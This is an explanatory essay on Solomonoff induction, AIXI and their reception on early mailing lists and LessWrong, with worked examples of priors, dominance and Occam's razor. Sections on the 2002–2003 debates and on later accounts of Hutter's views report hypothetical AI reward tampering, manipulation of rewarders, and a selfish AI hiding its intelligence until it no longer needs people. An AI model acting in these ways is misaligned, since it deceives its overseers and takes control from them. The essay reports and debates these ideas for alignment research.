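# Solomonoff Induction as an Ideal of Reasoning in Rationalist and Early AI Alignment Writing

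## Solomonoff induction and the community that adopted it

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical method for predicting what comes next in a sequence of data. It takes every computer program that could have produced the data so far, gives short programs more weight than long ones, and averages their predictions. The American mathematician Ray Solomonoff published it in 1964 as a general theory of induction, which is reasoning from past observations to future ones. No computer can carry out the method exactly, however much time and memory it has.

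Its advocates still treat it as an ideal. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that it settles what optimal inductive reasoning is. Writers at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the future of artificial intelligence, and on the website LessWrong took a similar view. They used it to give an exact meaning to Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler explanations, and treated it as a standard for judging how people and machines reason. From about 2014, writers at the same institute, by then renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that Solomonoff induction is the wrong ideal even for a reasoner with unlimited computing power, because it places the reasoner outside the world it reasons about.

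### Hypotheses as programs

The method starts from data written as a string of bits (zeros and ones). A photograph can be written this way, and so can a record of the days on which the sun rose. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that any problem of inductive reasoning, even learning a concept or fitting a curve, becomes a problem of predicting the next symbols in a string. However, Neth (2022) points out in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that the state of the stock market can be encoded in many ways, and that the predictions depend on the encoding.

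A hypothesis about the data is a program, which is a finite list of instructions, written as a string of bits, that makes a computer print a sequence. One example is "Print 0, then 1, and repeat forever." If a hypothesis involves chance, its program computes a probability for each possible next bit.

Programs need a machine to run on. In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape by following a fixed table of rules. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other such device by reading that device's rules as part of its input, so it can run any program. An ordinary laptop with unlimited memory would be a universal machine. The number of bits each program takes depends on the machine, much as it depends on the programming language.

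Once a machine is chosen, the program length, or Kolmogorov complexity, of an output is the number of bits in the shortest program that produces it. Rathmanner and Hutter compare a thousand nines in a row with a thousand random digits. A one-line loop prints the nines, but the random digits have no pattern that would shorten the program, so even the shortest one has to contain all thousand of them.

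The Solomonoff prior assigns each program a starting probability, or weight, based on its length. A program of 10 bits gets weight 2⁻¹⁰, or 1/1,024, and each further bit halves the weight. This is also the chance of producing the program by flipping a coin for each bit. The weights must add up to at most 1, and there are infinitely many programs, so the weights cannot all be equal. Weights that halve with each bit stay within the limit as long as no program is the beginning of another. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, proves this by placing the programs along a line from 0 to 1. The program 10, for example, covers every number whose binary expansion begins 0.10, a stretch of length 1/4. If no program is the beginning of another, the stretches do not overlap, so their total length is at most 1.

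When new data arrive, Bayes' rule multiplies each program's weight by the probability that the program gave to those data, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. The prediction for the next bit is the weighted average of the programs' predictions.

### An example with three programs

Suppose the data are 010101 and, to keep the arithmetic small, only three programs exist. The lengths are made up.

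| Program | Length | Starting weight | Probability of 010101 | Weight after the data | Probability that 0 comes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: alternate 0 and 1 forever | 10 bits | 2⁻¹⁰ | 1 | 8 × 2⁻¹³ | 1 |
| B: alternate for six bits, then print ones | 12 bits | 2⁻¹² | 1 | 2 × 2⁻¹³ | 0 |
| C: toss a fair coin for each bit | 7 bits | 2⁻⁷ | 2⁻⁶ | 1 × 2⁻¹³ | 1/2 |

The coin starts with about 86% of the total weight because it is the shortest program. Each new bit halves its weight, since a fair coin gives each bit probability ½. The weights of A and B don't change, because both gave every bit probability 1. After three bits, A and the coin have equal weight. After six, the weights of A, B and the coin are in the ratio 8:2:1, so the probability that the next bit is 0 is (8 + 0 + ½)/11 = 8.5/11, or about 77%.

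A and B fit the six bits equally well. A has four times B's weight only because it is two bits shorter, and this weighting by length is the method's entire version of Occam's razor. If the seventh bit is 0, B is ruled out, A outweighs the coin 16 to 1, and the probability that the next bit is 1 is about 97%. If the seventh bit is 1, A is ruled out, and the probability of another 1 is 90%.

The full method does the same sum over infinitely many hypotheses. Write K(h) for the length of the shortest program for hypothesis h, and h(x) for the probability that h gives to the data x. The mixture of all the hypotheses gives the data the probability

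ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−K(h)) · h(x), summed over every h,

and the probability that 0 comes next is ξ(x0)/ξ(x), where x0 is the data with a 0 added at the end.

Solomonoff also had a version in which no program contains any chance at all:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p)), summed over every program p whose output begins with x,

counting each program only up to the last bit it needs in order to print x. M(x) is the probability that the machine prints x when its input is a stream of coin tosses. The fair coin from the table enters this sum as a 7-bit instruction to copy the rest of the input. To print 010101 it needs exactly six more bits of input, so its length is 13 and its weight 2⁻¹³, the same as before. Rathmanner and Hutter report that the two formulas agree up to a constant factor, because any hypothesis involving chance amounts to a mixture of hypotheses without it. A LessWrong post, *A Technical Introduction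 to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, takes the random-input picture as its only assumption about the world and derives a preference for short hypotheses from it.

### The dominance bound

The main mathematical result about the method compares it with every predictor that a computer could run. The comparison usually scores predictors by logarithmic loss. A predictor that gave probability q to the bit that occurred has a loss of −log₂ q bits, which is 0 bits if q was 1, 1 bit if q was 1/2, and 2 bits if q was 1/4. The probabilities of successive bits multiply to give the predictor's probability for the whole string, so its losses add up to −log₂ of that probability.

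Now take any computable predictor h whose shortest program is K bits long. It is one of the terms in the sum that defines ξ(x), and no other term is negative. So

ξ(x) ≥ 2^(−K) · h(x).

Taking −log₂ of both sides gives

loss of the mixture ≤ loss of h + K.

Under this property, called dominance, the mixture's total loss exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most a fixed number of bits, equal to the predictor's length. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, proves the general form, in which the excess is at most −log₂ of the predictor's starting weight. He doubts that the result supports a preference for simplicity, partly because it holds whatever the starting weights are.

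In the three-program example, the programs share all the weight and A starts with 4/37 of it, so the bound limits the mixture's total loss to at most log₂(37/4), about 3.2 bits, more than A's. On 010101 the mixture loses 2.75 bits and A loses none. If the alternation continues forever, all the mixture's future losses will therefore total less than half a bit.

The bound holds for every individual string, not just on average, whatever the string's length or source. Even if no program can imitate the source, the mixture still does almost as well as the best program. If a program of K bits generates the data, always guessing the bit that the mixture rates more probable leads to at most K wrong guesses. Each wrong guess means that the mixture gave the actual bit a probability of 1/2 or less, which adds at least one bit of loss, and the total loss cannot exceed K. For data from a computable source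 that involves chance, Rathmanner and Hutter cite a theorem that Solomonoff published in 1978. It bounds the expected sum of the squared differences between the mixture's probabilities and the true ones by roughly 0.69 × K. Since this sum stays finite even over an infinite sequence, the mixture's probabilities must converge to the true ones.

In *Solomonoff induction*, an encyclopedia entry on LessWrong, Yudkowsky (2015) illustrates the result by imagining that the mixture contains an exact copy of you, trying to predict the same string. Solomonoff induction does worse than the copy by only a bounded amount. The illustration assumes that a program could copy a person, and it leaves out how large the bound could be. If the copy took 10¹⁵ bits to write down, Solomonoff induction could do up to 10¹⁵ bits worse than you, and the guarantee would be of very little use on a short string.

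### What a change of machine costs

All these lengths depend on the universal machine. Let U and V be two of them. Since V can imitate U, there is some fixed program for V, say c bits long, that translates programs written for U. Put this translator in front of any program for U and the combination runs on V. Hence

K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + c

for every string x, with the same c each time. A second translator gives a constant for the opposite direction. This is the invariance theorem. In the dominance bound, a move from U to V adds at most c bits to the allowance for each rival, however long the data run.

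A constant can still be large, and with only six bits of data it can determine the prediction. On a machine with a built-in instruction for B's odd pattern, B could take 6 bits instead of 12 while A and C keep their lengths. After 010101 the weights would be 8:128:1, and the probability that 0 comes next would fall from 77% to 6%. If the next bit is 0, B is ruled out, so the loss of about four bits occurs only once. Neth calls such machines "gruesome", after Nelson Goodman's puzzle about why we expect emeralds to stay green, and finds nothing in the formalism that excludes them. Neth also gives the usual reply, that the priors from different machines come to agree as data accumulate.

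Rathmanner and Hutter concede that for any string, there is some machine on which its program length is 1. They regard such machines as unnatural, since someone would have to know the string in advance and build it into the hardware. They propose to call a machine natural if a short translator for it exists on an agreed reference machine, but admit that nobody has agreed on the reference machine and that picking the most natural one would be circular. Sterkenburg points out that the difference in program length per bit of data vanishes if two machines are fixed before the data grows, but can be any size if the machines are chosen after the data is fixed. The invariance theorem is therefore reassuring about long sequences but offers little help in judging which of two hypotheses is simpler now.

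### Why no computer can run it

Calculating M(010101) exactly requires knowing every program whose output begins with those six bits. Some programs run for a very long time before they print anything and some never print at all, and Turing proved that no procedure can tell for every program whether it will finish. A computer can only run all the programs in rotation and add each one's weight to a total when the right bits appear. The total approaches the true value from below, but nobody knows at any point how much is missing.

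Predictions are even harder to compute. Each one is a ratio of two such totals, so it can rise or fall as the estimates of those totals improve. According to Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a computer can approximate the Solomonoff prior from below, but can compute its predictions only in the limit. This means a program can produce guesses that approach the right answer, but nothing indicates when they are close.

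No computable predictor, however clever its formula, can dominate all the others. The philosopher Hilary Putnam published the underlying argument in 1963, against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to construct a formal logic of induction. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) gives perhaps the simplest version. Given any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by always choosing as the next bit whichever one the predictor rates less probable given the bits so far (either one, if they tie). This procedure is itself a program, only slightly longer than the predictor, so the sequence is computable. The predictor loses at least one bit at every step of this sequence, while a rival that follows the procedure loses nothing. The gap between their losses eventually exceeds any constant, so the predictor does not dominate the rival.

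The mixture of A, B and C, which a computer can easily run, illustrates this. If the sequence is a 1 followed by zeros forever, the first bit eliminates A and B, because both predicted a 0. Only the coin is left, so the mixture keeps losing one bit per step forever, even though the pattern is obvious. Adding a program for that pattern fixes this failure, but the recipe then yields a new sequence on which the enlarged mixture fails.

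Legg also concludes that a computable predictor able to learn every sequence that a program of up to n bits can generate must itself be at least about n bits long. So no short computable predictor can be general-purpose, even with unlimited running time.

Solomonoff, and later Kolmogorov's student Leonid Levin, who made the theory rigorous, partly avoided the obstacle by admitting programs that may stop printing partway. The probabilities that the next bit is 0 or 1 can then add up to less than 1, because some programs print the data so far and then nothing more. This allows the mixture to belong to the same class as the hypotheses it combines, which is impossible for a mixture of all computable hypotheses whose probabilities always add up to 1. Sterkenburg shows that this advantage does not extend to the mixture's predictions, which require a more powerful kind of computation than the mixture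 itself.

### From prediction to action: AIXI

Solomonoff induction only makes predictions. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter extended it to an agent that acts, called AIXI, which *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) dates to a paper from 2000. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) defines AIXI as an agent that takes turns with its environment. In each cycle the agent outputs an action and receives an observation and a number, the reward. The hypotheses are programs that take the agent's actions as input and return observations and rewards, and every program of length l that fits the history so far has weight 2⁻ˡ. For each available action, AIXI calculates the weighted average of the total reward up to some horizon, assuming that it will also choose the best action in every later cycle. It then takes the action with the highest average. The agent and environment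 are separate machines connected only by their input and output tapes, and this separation later became the main reason for objecting to AIXI as a model of a physical machine. AIXI is uncomputable because the mixture it uses is uncomputable. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report with Hutter and Legg among its authors, still use AIXI as the theoretical upper limit of machine intelligence, which real systems can only approximate from below.

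Hutter's computable variant, AIXItl, considers only programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps per cycle. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will earn. AIXItl discards every program for which it cannot find a proof, within a set length, that the program never overestimates its reward. In each cycle it then takes the action of the remaining program with the highest estimate. Measured by these estimates, it does at least as well as any single agent that meets the same limits and has such a proof. Its computing time is of order t × 2ˡ per cycle. With l at 100 bits, 2ˡ is already about 10³⁰, and the search for proofs before the first cycle typically takes far longer than a single cycle.

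### The Singularity Institute and LessWrong

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on artificial intelligence, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. It originally aimed to speed up the arrival of machines more intelligent than people. Within a few years Yudkowsky came to think that such machines would be disastrous by default, and the institute turned to working out how to make them safe. It was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013.

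Most of the writing about Solomonoff induction as a guide to thought appeared on two websites. Overcoming Bias, a group blog about errors in human judgement, opened in November 2006 with Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson as its main authors. In early 2009 Yudkowsky started LessWrong, where any member could post essays and vote on other members' essays, and his earlier posts moved there. The several hundred essays he wrote between 2006 and 2009 are called the Sequences. They cover probability, quantum physics and the philosophy of mind, among other subjects, and they gave LessWrong's readers, who came to call themselves rationalists, a shared vocabulary. MIRI published an edited version in 2015 as the book *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*.

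Luke Muehlhauser, previously a blogger on atheism and philosophy, was the institute's executive director from late 2011 until 2015. He wrote the first half of "An Intuitive Explanation of Solomonoff Induction", which Alex Altair completed and posted on LessWrong in 2012. It introduced many readers without mathematical training to the subject. Rob Bensinger joined the institute's staff in 2013 and wrote the introductions to the 2015 book. In a series of LessWrong essays from late 2013 and 2014, he also argued against the community's adoption of Solomonoff induction as an ideal.

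## Early arguments about AIXI at the Singularity Institute, 2002–2003

Yudkowsky was already arguing against AIXI on email discussion lists in 2003, several years before his essays made Solomonoff induction popular with LessWrong's readers. He objected to how AIXI chooses its actions, not to how it predicts, and he defended its powers of induction when someone else suggested a weakness there. Members of these lists had been writing about Solomonoff's prior since at least 2000.

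### The universal prior on the early lists

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, had started the everything-list for people interested in the idea that every possible universe exists. If they all exist, an observer needs a way to weight them to expect one future over another. List members called such a weighting a measure. Mazer (2001), in *Global measure and "one structure, one vote"*, asked where a measure over everything could come from. Michiel de Jong answered that even if no correct measure exists, Solomonoff's universal prior allows predictions as if one did, because it comes within a constant factor of any candidate. This dominance property holds only for candidates that a computer could at least approximate.

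Jürgen Schmidhuber, who worked at the same Swiss research institute as Hutter, also wrote to the list. In *Re: on formally describable universes and measures*, Dai (2000) quotes him on priors even broader than Solomonoff's. These priors still assign a vanishing probability to truly random universes, but not to certain universes that only look random. By 2004 the subject was basic knowledge on the list. In *recommended books*, Dai (2004) wanted Ming Li and Paul Vitányi's textbook on Kolmogorov complexity to be required reading for every member.

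Rideau (2001) recommended Solomonoff's principle as a neat formal version of Occam's razor in *Re: Solomonoff vs Bayes*, a post to the Extropians list, where people discussed how technology might transform human life. He added that the principle leaves out by design the effort of finding the simplest explanation, and that a more useful theory would include it. He also thought that guarantees about the very long run were of little interest without figures for shorter runs.

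Hutter posted his theory to the everything-list for discussion on 24 April 2002. He presented it as a decision-maker that acts optimally in any environment, assuming only that the environment follows some unknown but computable probability distribution. Dai (2002), in *Re: decision theory papers*, replied the next day with an early form of the argument that AIXI would go after its reward signal.

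Dai noted that in Hutter's model the rewards come from the environment, so whatever the agent is supposed to achieve has to be written into the part of the environment that calculates them. If that part is less intelligent than the agent, the agent can find its weaknesses and collect rewards without achieving anything. Dai compared this to drug abuse. Assuming a sufficiently clever evaluator would not solve the problem, because someone would then have to explain how the evaluator works.

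Dai suggested moving the evaluation into the agent and letting its goals refer to the state of the environment, not just to the agent's inputs. People care about things they will never observe, such as what happens after their deaths, and a goal defined over inputs cannot express that. But the change would require a way to describe the internal states of arbitrary programs, and Dai thought there was very little theory to build on.

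### Yudkowsky's challenge to AIXItl

A year later the discussion had moved to the AGI list, which was about building artificial general intelligence, or machines with abilities as broad as a person's. Participants included Ben Goertzel, an American researcher who was building such a system, called Novamente, and Shane Legg, who later took a doctorate under Hutter and co-founded DeepMind.

*Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (Hutter, 2000) describes AIXItl, the computable variant of AIXI, as superior to any other agent with the same limits on running time and program length. Yudkowsky disputed this, saying he knew of a fair and physically possible challenge on which AIXItl would do worse than a human whose thinking fitted within those limits. Only reward would count as success, so nobody could dismiss the result as a disagreement about whether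 the machine was safe or kind.

Legg guessed that the challenge was a test on mathematical statements, including some like those Kurt Gödel constructed, with a reward for each correct answer. A Gödel statement for a formal system amounts to the claim that the system cannot prove the statement. Legg thought this sounded too much like Roger Penrose, the mathematical physicist who argues that people can see that such statements are true but machines following fixed rules cannot.

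Yudkowsky said it was something quite different, and explained why AIXItl would do well on Legg's test. His example was the system of *Principia Mathematica*, Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead's attempt to derive mathematics from logic. Gödel proved that if this system is consistent, its Gödel statement is true but has no proof within the system. This conditional result does have a proof within the system, so a machine can reach it too. But nobody knows that the system is consistent, only that mathematicians have found no contradiction so far. Neither people nor machines can deduce the Gödel statement. People believe it only by induction from the absence of contradictions, and AIXItl can make the same induction.

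He predicted that in the test AIXItl would learn something like the rules of *Principia* from the first few theorems. When it lost a reward by getting a Gödel statement wrong, it would move to a more complicated method that marked such statements true. Eventually it would reproduce the examiner's procedure for deciding what counted as true. If that procedure was beyond its limits, it would still do at least as well as any human within those limits.

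Yudkowsky expected people to do much worse. Someone who learned to recognize the self-reference in these statements, and was always rewarded for answering "true", would probably keep answering "true" out of habit. The examiner could then slip in a statement about that person, such as "You will never call this sentence true", which becomes false if the person calls it true.

The answer refutes Legg's suggestion if AIXItl can match any reasoner of its own size. But Hutter's guarantee covers only programs that come with the required proof about their reward estimates, and a human method of judging mathematics may not have such a proof.

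### Playing against a copy

Yudkowsky told Goertzel that he saw AIXI's real weakness as soon as he read the definition, which was that its decision process "can't handle Golden correlations". He said he had explained the term to only two other people, and that the challenge was a way to show the flaw without using it. But in a message to Dai on the same list, he set out what he called the Golden Law, which states that an agent's decision is correlated with the decisions of every process that reasons in a mathematically similar way. The agent should therefore judge an action by what would follow if all those processes produced the same action.

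He applied this to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players separately choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each player earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and the other player earns nothing. Defecting earns more whatever the other player does. But if the players reason identically, they will make the same choice, so the only results are 3 points each or 1 point each, and both should cooperate. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had called this superrationality. Dai pointed out that game theorists did not generally accept it. Yudkowsky replied that it followed from Dai's own rule of weighting each possible outcome by its probability if the agent chose a given action. He also stressed that it does not require altruism, since a completely selfish player gains by it.

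In 2011, LessWrong members looking back at the debate described the challenge as a Prisoner's Dilemma of this type, which AIXI loses because it lacks reflectivity, the ability to reason about itself. After reading Yudkowsky's 2003 message, one of them summed up the worry as AIXI defecting against its own mirror image.

AIXItl would have trouble here because it treats the other player as part of its environment. If it expects the other player to cooperate with probability q regardless of its own choice, cooperating earns 3q on average and defecting earns 1 + 4q. So it defects, its copy makes the same calculation, and each earns 1 point. To predict the copy by running it, AIXItl would need a hypothesis that contained AIXItl. But it considers only programs that take at most t steps per cycle, and AIXItl takes about t × 2ˡ. The unlimited AIXI has the same problem, because it considers only computable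 hypotheses and is not itself computable. A person can notice that the opponent is an exact copy and conclude that both will make the same choice.

AIXI may be able to cooperate with its copy without modelling itself. In each cycle it acts before it receives its observation, so its hypotheses include a short program in which the other player's move always equals AIXI's own. Suppose that the only other hypothesis left is that the opponent always defects, and that n rounds remain. Cooperating once to test the copying hypothesis, and continuing if the opponent also cooperates, has a higher expected payoff than constant defection whenever that hypothesis has more than 1/(2n + 1) of the weight. This threshold is a third for a single round and about half a percent for 100 rounds. A long game could therefore lead AIXI to cooperate with its copy, and the challenge is most serious when the players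 meet only once. AIXItl could behave differently, since it picks one program by its provable estimate instead of averaging over hypotheses.

A defeat would not contradict Hutter's theorem either. The theorem compares agents in the same environment, whereas here AIXItl faces AIXItl and the human faces a human. People still disputed whether that was fair in 2011. One LessWrong commenter complained that Yudkowsky was grading minds on cherry-picked games, and that for every game that rewards a given feature, another punishes it. Someone else answered that the Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard introduction to problems of cooperation. That is a reasonable defense of the choice of game, but the objection applies better to the choice of opponent, since exact copies are rare among people, though they would be common among computer programs.

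*AIXI and Existential Despair*, a later LessWrong post, treats it as established that a physical approximation of AIXI could not recognize itself in a mirror. Hutter seems to have been less worried. A commenter on *The Problem with AIXI*, another LessWrong post, had discussed the matter with him and said his view was roughly that an agent with a camera would watch itself act and so form a model of its own hardware. The commenter allowed one possible exception, the part that produces the actions, which is the part that matters when the agent faces a copy of itself.

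### What Goertzel made of it

Goertzel was not persuaded that there are problems people solve easily but AIXI cannot solve even in principle. He wrote, "I don't see this, nor do I believe it". He also said that he had not thought very hard about AIXI, and that he expected to learn more from experiments with working systems than from theory.

His other objection concerned the amount of computation AIXItl needs. Hutter later put a selection of the list's messages on his website, with the names removed, as *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*. One message, probably by Goertzel since it uses his definition of intelligence, accepts that AIXItl is provably about as intelligent as any program of the same length. But it calls the work more exciting in theory than in practice, because AIXItl has to try every other program before it finds the best one. Another contributor thought AIXItl could need little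 enough computation to reach human-level intelligence on ordinary chips. None of the selected messages addresses Yudkowsky's challenge.

Yudkowsky used AIXI mainly to test people's intuitions about safety. Goertzel thought that programmers could teach a machine morality through experience and learn what they needed to know along the way. Whenever Yudkowsky pointed out a flaw in such a plan, its proponent could reply that the finished system would have an extra feature to deal with it. AIXI is completely defined mathematically, so nobody can add features to it during an argument. Yudkowsky asked Goertzel to accept a "practice loss" if he could show that Goertzel's strategy, applied to AIXI, would wipe out humanity without Goertzel having noticed the danger.

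Yudkowsky's example in that message was about a different machine, a completely selfish AI whose programmer punishes it whenever it fails to cooperate. The AI appears to learn to be good, because cooperating serves its interests while the programmer controls it. Once it is much more intelligent, it works out how intelligent the programmer expects it to be, pretends to be no more intelligent than that, and offers useful inventions until it no longer needs people. Goertzel had already agreed that a hidden failure of this kind could happen, but had read nothing by Yudkowsky that supported even a rough estimate of its probability. Yudkowsky replied that nobody could prove such a thing formally, because it depends on the kinds of mistakes people tend to make, but that every error about AI morality he had met so far could lead to a failure like this. He based his broader claim, that AI morality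 had no significant chance of going right by accident, on a theory he had not published, so Goertzel had little to examine.

### Later accounts of Hutter's view on rewards

The best-known version of the reward argument came years later, in Yudkowsky's reply to a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute by Holden Karnofsky, who ran the charity evaluator GiveWell. Yudkowsky wrote that Hutter had come to realize, after discussions with the institute's staff, that AIXI would kill its users and seize control of its reward button. When a LessWrong member who knew Hutter slightly asked him about this, Hutter answered, "I never said that. These are mainly open questions."

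Carl Shulman, a researcher at the institute, had also written that Yudkowsky's argument convinced AIXI's "originators". When the same member asked for his source, Shulman remembered overhearing part of a conversation at one of the institute's conferences, in which the other person, who was Schmidhuber rather than Hutter, first resisted and then agreed. Yudkowsky agreed to let Hutter's denial be published. He suspected that Hutter had been convinced and had later forgotten it, but accepted that his own memory might be wrong. He recalled Hutter responding to the worry by proposing a version of AIXI that gave almost no weight to anything beyond the next few seconds, so that it would keep pressing its button as long as it expected no immediate interruption.

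Hutter's published work fits his own account better. In his 2005 book on AIXI, he warned that a sufficiently intelligent agent might manipulate or threaten the people who reward it, and called this a problem with any intelligence greater than ours. If there were no people to manipulate, AIXI might tamper with its reward signal directly. He thought it would probably resist, as most people resist hard drugs, because tampering was unlikely to help it survive. According to a LessWrong member, he claimed in a 2010 talk to have a proof, covering some cases but not all, that AIXI would not tamper with its reward. So he had considered the danger but had not conceded that AIXI would kill anyone.

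The comparison with drugs works only if tampering shortens the agent's life. An agent that could fix its reward at the maximum and also protect itself would have no reason not to tamper, and the people able to switch it off would be an obvious threat. Dai used drug abuse as an example of the problem in a 2002 message, and said in 2011 that Hutter had never replied to the message.

Hutter later worked on a solution with Cohen and Vellambi. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020) starts from the dangers of a machine with general intelligence. In further work on the idea, the three reviewed the arguments that AIXI would seek unlimited power, including over people, to control its own reward, and designed a variant that learns not to seek such power.

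## Occam's razor restated as program length

Yudkowsky objected to AIXI but not to its method of prediction. In *Occam's Razor* (2007), a short post on Overcoming Bias, he used that method to explain what makes one explanation simpler than another. He began with a joke by the science fiction writer Robert Heinlein that if we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts, the answer is always "The lady down the street is a witch; she did it," a short sentence that no fact contradicts.

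Yudkowsky's reply amounts to the following argument.

1. The length of a sentence does not measure the complexity of what it describes, because words are labels for concepts that the listener already has.
2. A computer has no such concepts, so a program must contain them. The length of the shortest program is therefore a better measure.
3. By this measure Maxwell's equations, the laws of electricity and magnetism, are simpler than Thor, a mind that throws lightning when it is angry.
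4. A hypothesis fits the data only to the extent that it gives them a high probability. Its probabilities must add up to 1, so it can favor some outcomes only at the expense of others.
5. An extra bit of program is worthwhile only if it at least doubles the probability of the data.
6. "A witch did it" makes the program longer without making the data any more probable.

So Heinlein's sentence is neither simple nor a good fit.

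To show how words hide complexity, Yudkowsky shortens the witch sentence to the made-up word "Fnord". The explanation is one word long, but someone still has to tell the listener what "Fnord" means, and the word "witch" already relied on the same trick. Anger seems simple to people because they don't see the brain circuits that produce it. Maxwell's equations take longer to explain to a person, who may have to learn calculus first, but it is far easier to write a computer program that simulates them than one that simulates an intelligent, emotional mind.

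### One bit against a doubling

Suppose a coin lands HTTHHT. The hypothesis that the coin is fair gives this sequence a probability of 1/64, as it does any sequence of six tosses. The hypothesis that the coin was fixed to land HTTHHT gives it a probability of 1, so it fits 64 times better. Someone who looked only at fit would conclude that every coin was fixed to land as it did. But a program for the fixed coin has to store six results at one bit each, and under the Solomonoff prior those six extra bits divide its weight by 64, which cancels the gain in fit.

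A penalty milder than halving the weight for each extra bit would not work. If each extra bit divided the weight by only 1.5, then after 20 tosses of a fair coin, a program that stored all the results would outweigh the fair-coin hypothesis by a factor of (2/1.5)²⁰, or about 315, and its lead would grow with every toss. A harsher penalty would also prevent this, so the argument sets only a minimum. The exact halving comes from treating a program as a series of coin tosses.

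Yudkowsky contrasts this with HTHHTHHHTHHHHTHHHHHT, in which each run of heads is one longer than the last. A fair coin gives these 20 tosses a probability of about one in a million. Suppose that a program for the rule is 12 bits longer than the program for a fair coin (a made-up figure). Its starting weight is 4,096 times lower, but it fits the tosses 1,048,576 times better, so its final weight is 256 times higher. If the next seven tosses are six heads and a tail, that ratio grows to 32,768 without the program getting any longer. The program that stored HTTHHT would need another bit for each further toss it predicted correctly, so its weight could never exceed that of the fair-coin program.

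### What the witch adds

The same reasoning counts against the witch. To tell a friend that the lady down the street is a witch and produced the sequence 0101010101, you still have to read out all ten digits, so blaming her only makes the message longer. Saying "01, five times" would convey the sequence without listing every digit. If the witch was equally likely to produce any of the 1,024 possible sequences, this one had a probability of 1/1,024, the same as with a fair coin.

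A commenter objected that witches might like patterns, in which case witchcraft would make 01010101 more likely than a jumble. Yudkowsky answered that the message would then consist of the accusation, a program for the pattern and the remaining data, and would be shorter without the accusation. Another commenter took witchcraft to mean that some minds get what they want by unknown means. This version makes predictions and could shorten some messages while lengthening others, though the commenter thought that in realistic cases the message would still be longer than necessary. Yudkowsky agreed. His argument is therefore against explanations that would suit any outcome. A hypothesis that reliably predicted events from a witch's wishes would have to be judged on how well it predicted them.

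### Choosing one program or adding up all of them

The message to a friend comes from minimum message length, a statistical method that dates from 1968. The sender first states a hypothesis, then sends the data in a code that is efficient if the hypothesis is true. An efficient code uses −log₂ q bits for data of probability q, so the total length is

length of the hypothesis − log₂(probability it gives the data).

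The hypothesis with the shortest total length also has the greatest weight in Solomonoff induction after the data are observed, if both methods use the same code for hypotheses. Dowe (2010) connects the method of minimizing total length to the shortest input that makes a universal Turing machine print the data.

Yudkowsky calls the two methods nearly equivalent, and explains in a footnote that minimum message length chooses the shortest program while Solomonoff induction sums over all of them. Their predictions differ in the earlier example with three programs and the data 010101. Program A, which alternates forever, gives the shortest message, at 10 bits, so minimum message length chooses it and predicts a 0 next with probability 100%. Solomonoff induction's weighted sum gives a probability of 77%.

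In *Rejoinder*, Wallace and Dowe (1999) treat this as a difference of purpose. They use the single best hypothesis to infer what is going on, because a weighted average of rival hypotheses about, say, molecular bonds would be too cumbersome. For prediction they recommend averaging, especially when two very different hypotheses have almost the same message length. They also accept that a two-part message is longer than the data alone require, because it also names a hypothesis. In the example, a code based on the weighted sum would need about 9.5 bits instead of 10.

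Choosing between Thor and Maxwell's equations means selecting one hypothesis, as minimum message length inference does. Solomonoff induction never selects one, so the post's reasoning is closer to minimum message length than to the method it is meant to explain.

### Probable, useful or sparse

"Simpler is better" can mean that simpler theories are more likely to be true, that they are more useful to work with, or that a theory should posit as few things as possible. Yudkowsky means the first. He says that the more complex an explanation is, the more evidence it takes to find it among all the possible beliefs.

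The physicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys had proposed a similar rule for scientific laws. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity*, he gave a law a starting probability of 2⁻ᵏ, where k depends on the form of its equation and the size of its coefficients. Karl Popper objected that this can break the rules of probability. Every straight line is also a parabola whose squared term is zero, so "the law is a straight line" cannot be more probable than "the law is a parabola". Solomonoff's weights avoid the problem because they apply to individual hypotheses rather than to overlapping families.

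A preference for simple theories can make sense even if they are no more likely to be true. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in a page also called *Occam's Razor* (2016), thinks experience flatly contradicts the idea that simpler theories are more often true. He is more sympathetic to the philosopher Kevin Kelly's proposal that inquirers reach the truth faster if they stick to the simplest theory compatible with the evidence, though he doesn't find some of Kelly's definitions of "complexity" and "faster" compelling. In *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* (2025), Keinath-Esmail and Louis similarly defend learning methods that favor short hypotheses as a pragmatic basis for practical algorithms rather than as a justification of the razor.

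How much weight simplicity gets can depend on the aim. Statisticians commonly use two criteria to decide whether to add an adjustable parameter to a model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a view on which the goal of the Akaike criterion is accurate prediction and the goal of the Bayesian criterion is probable truth. By the formulas it gives, the Bayesian penalty for each extra parameter is about 3.5 times the Akaike penalty when there are 1,000 data points.

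Several of Yudkowsky's commenters complained that the real razor is only that entities must not be multiplied beyond necessity. That rule differs from a preference for short theories and can conflict with it. Astronomers who posited Neptune added a planet, but this let them explain the irregular orbits of other planets without complicating the laws of motion. A short program can likewise describe a world full of objects. Heinlein's witch hypothesis adds no new individual, since the lady down the street already exists, but it does add her powers, and program length is supposed to show how much complexity they add.

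### From English to code

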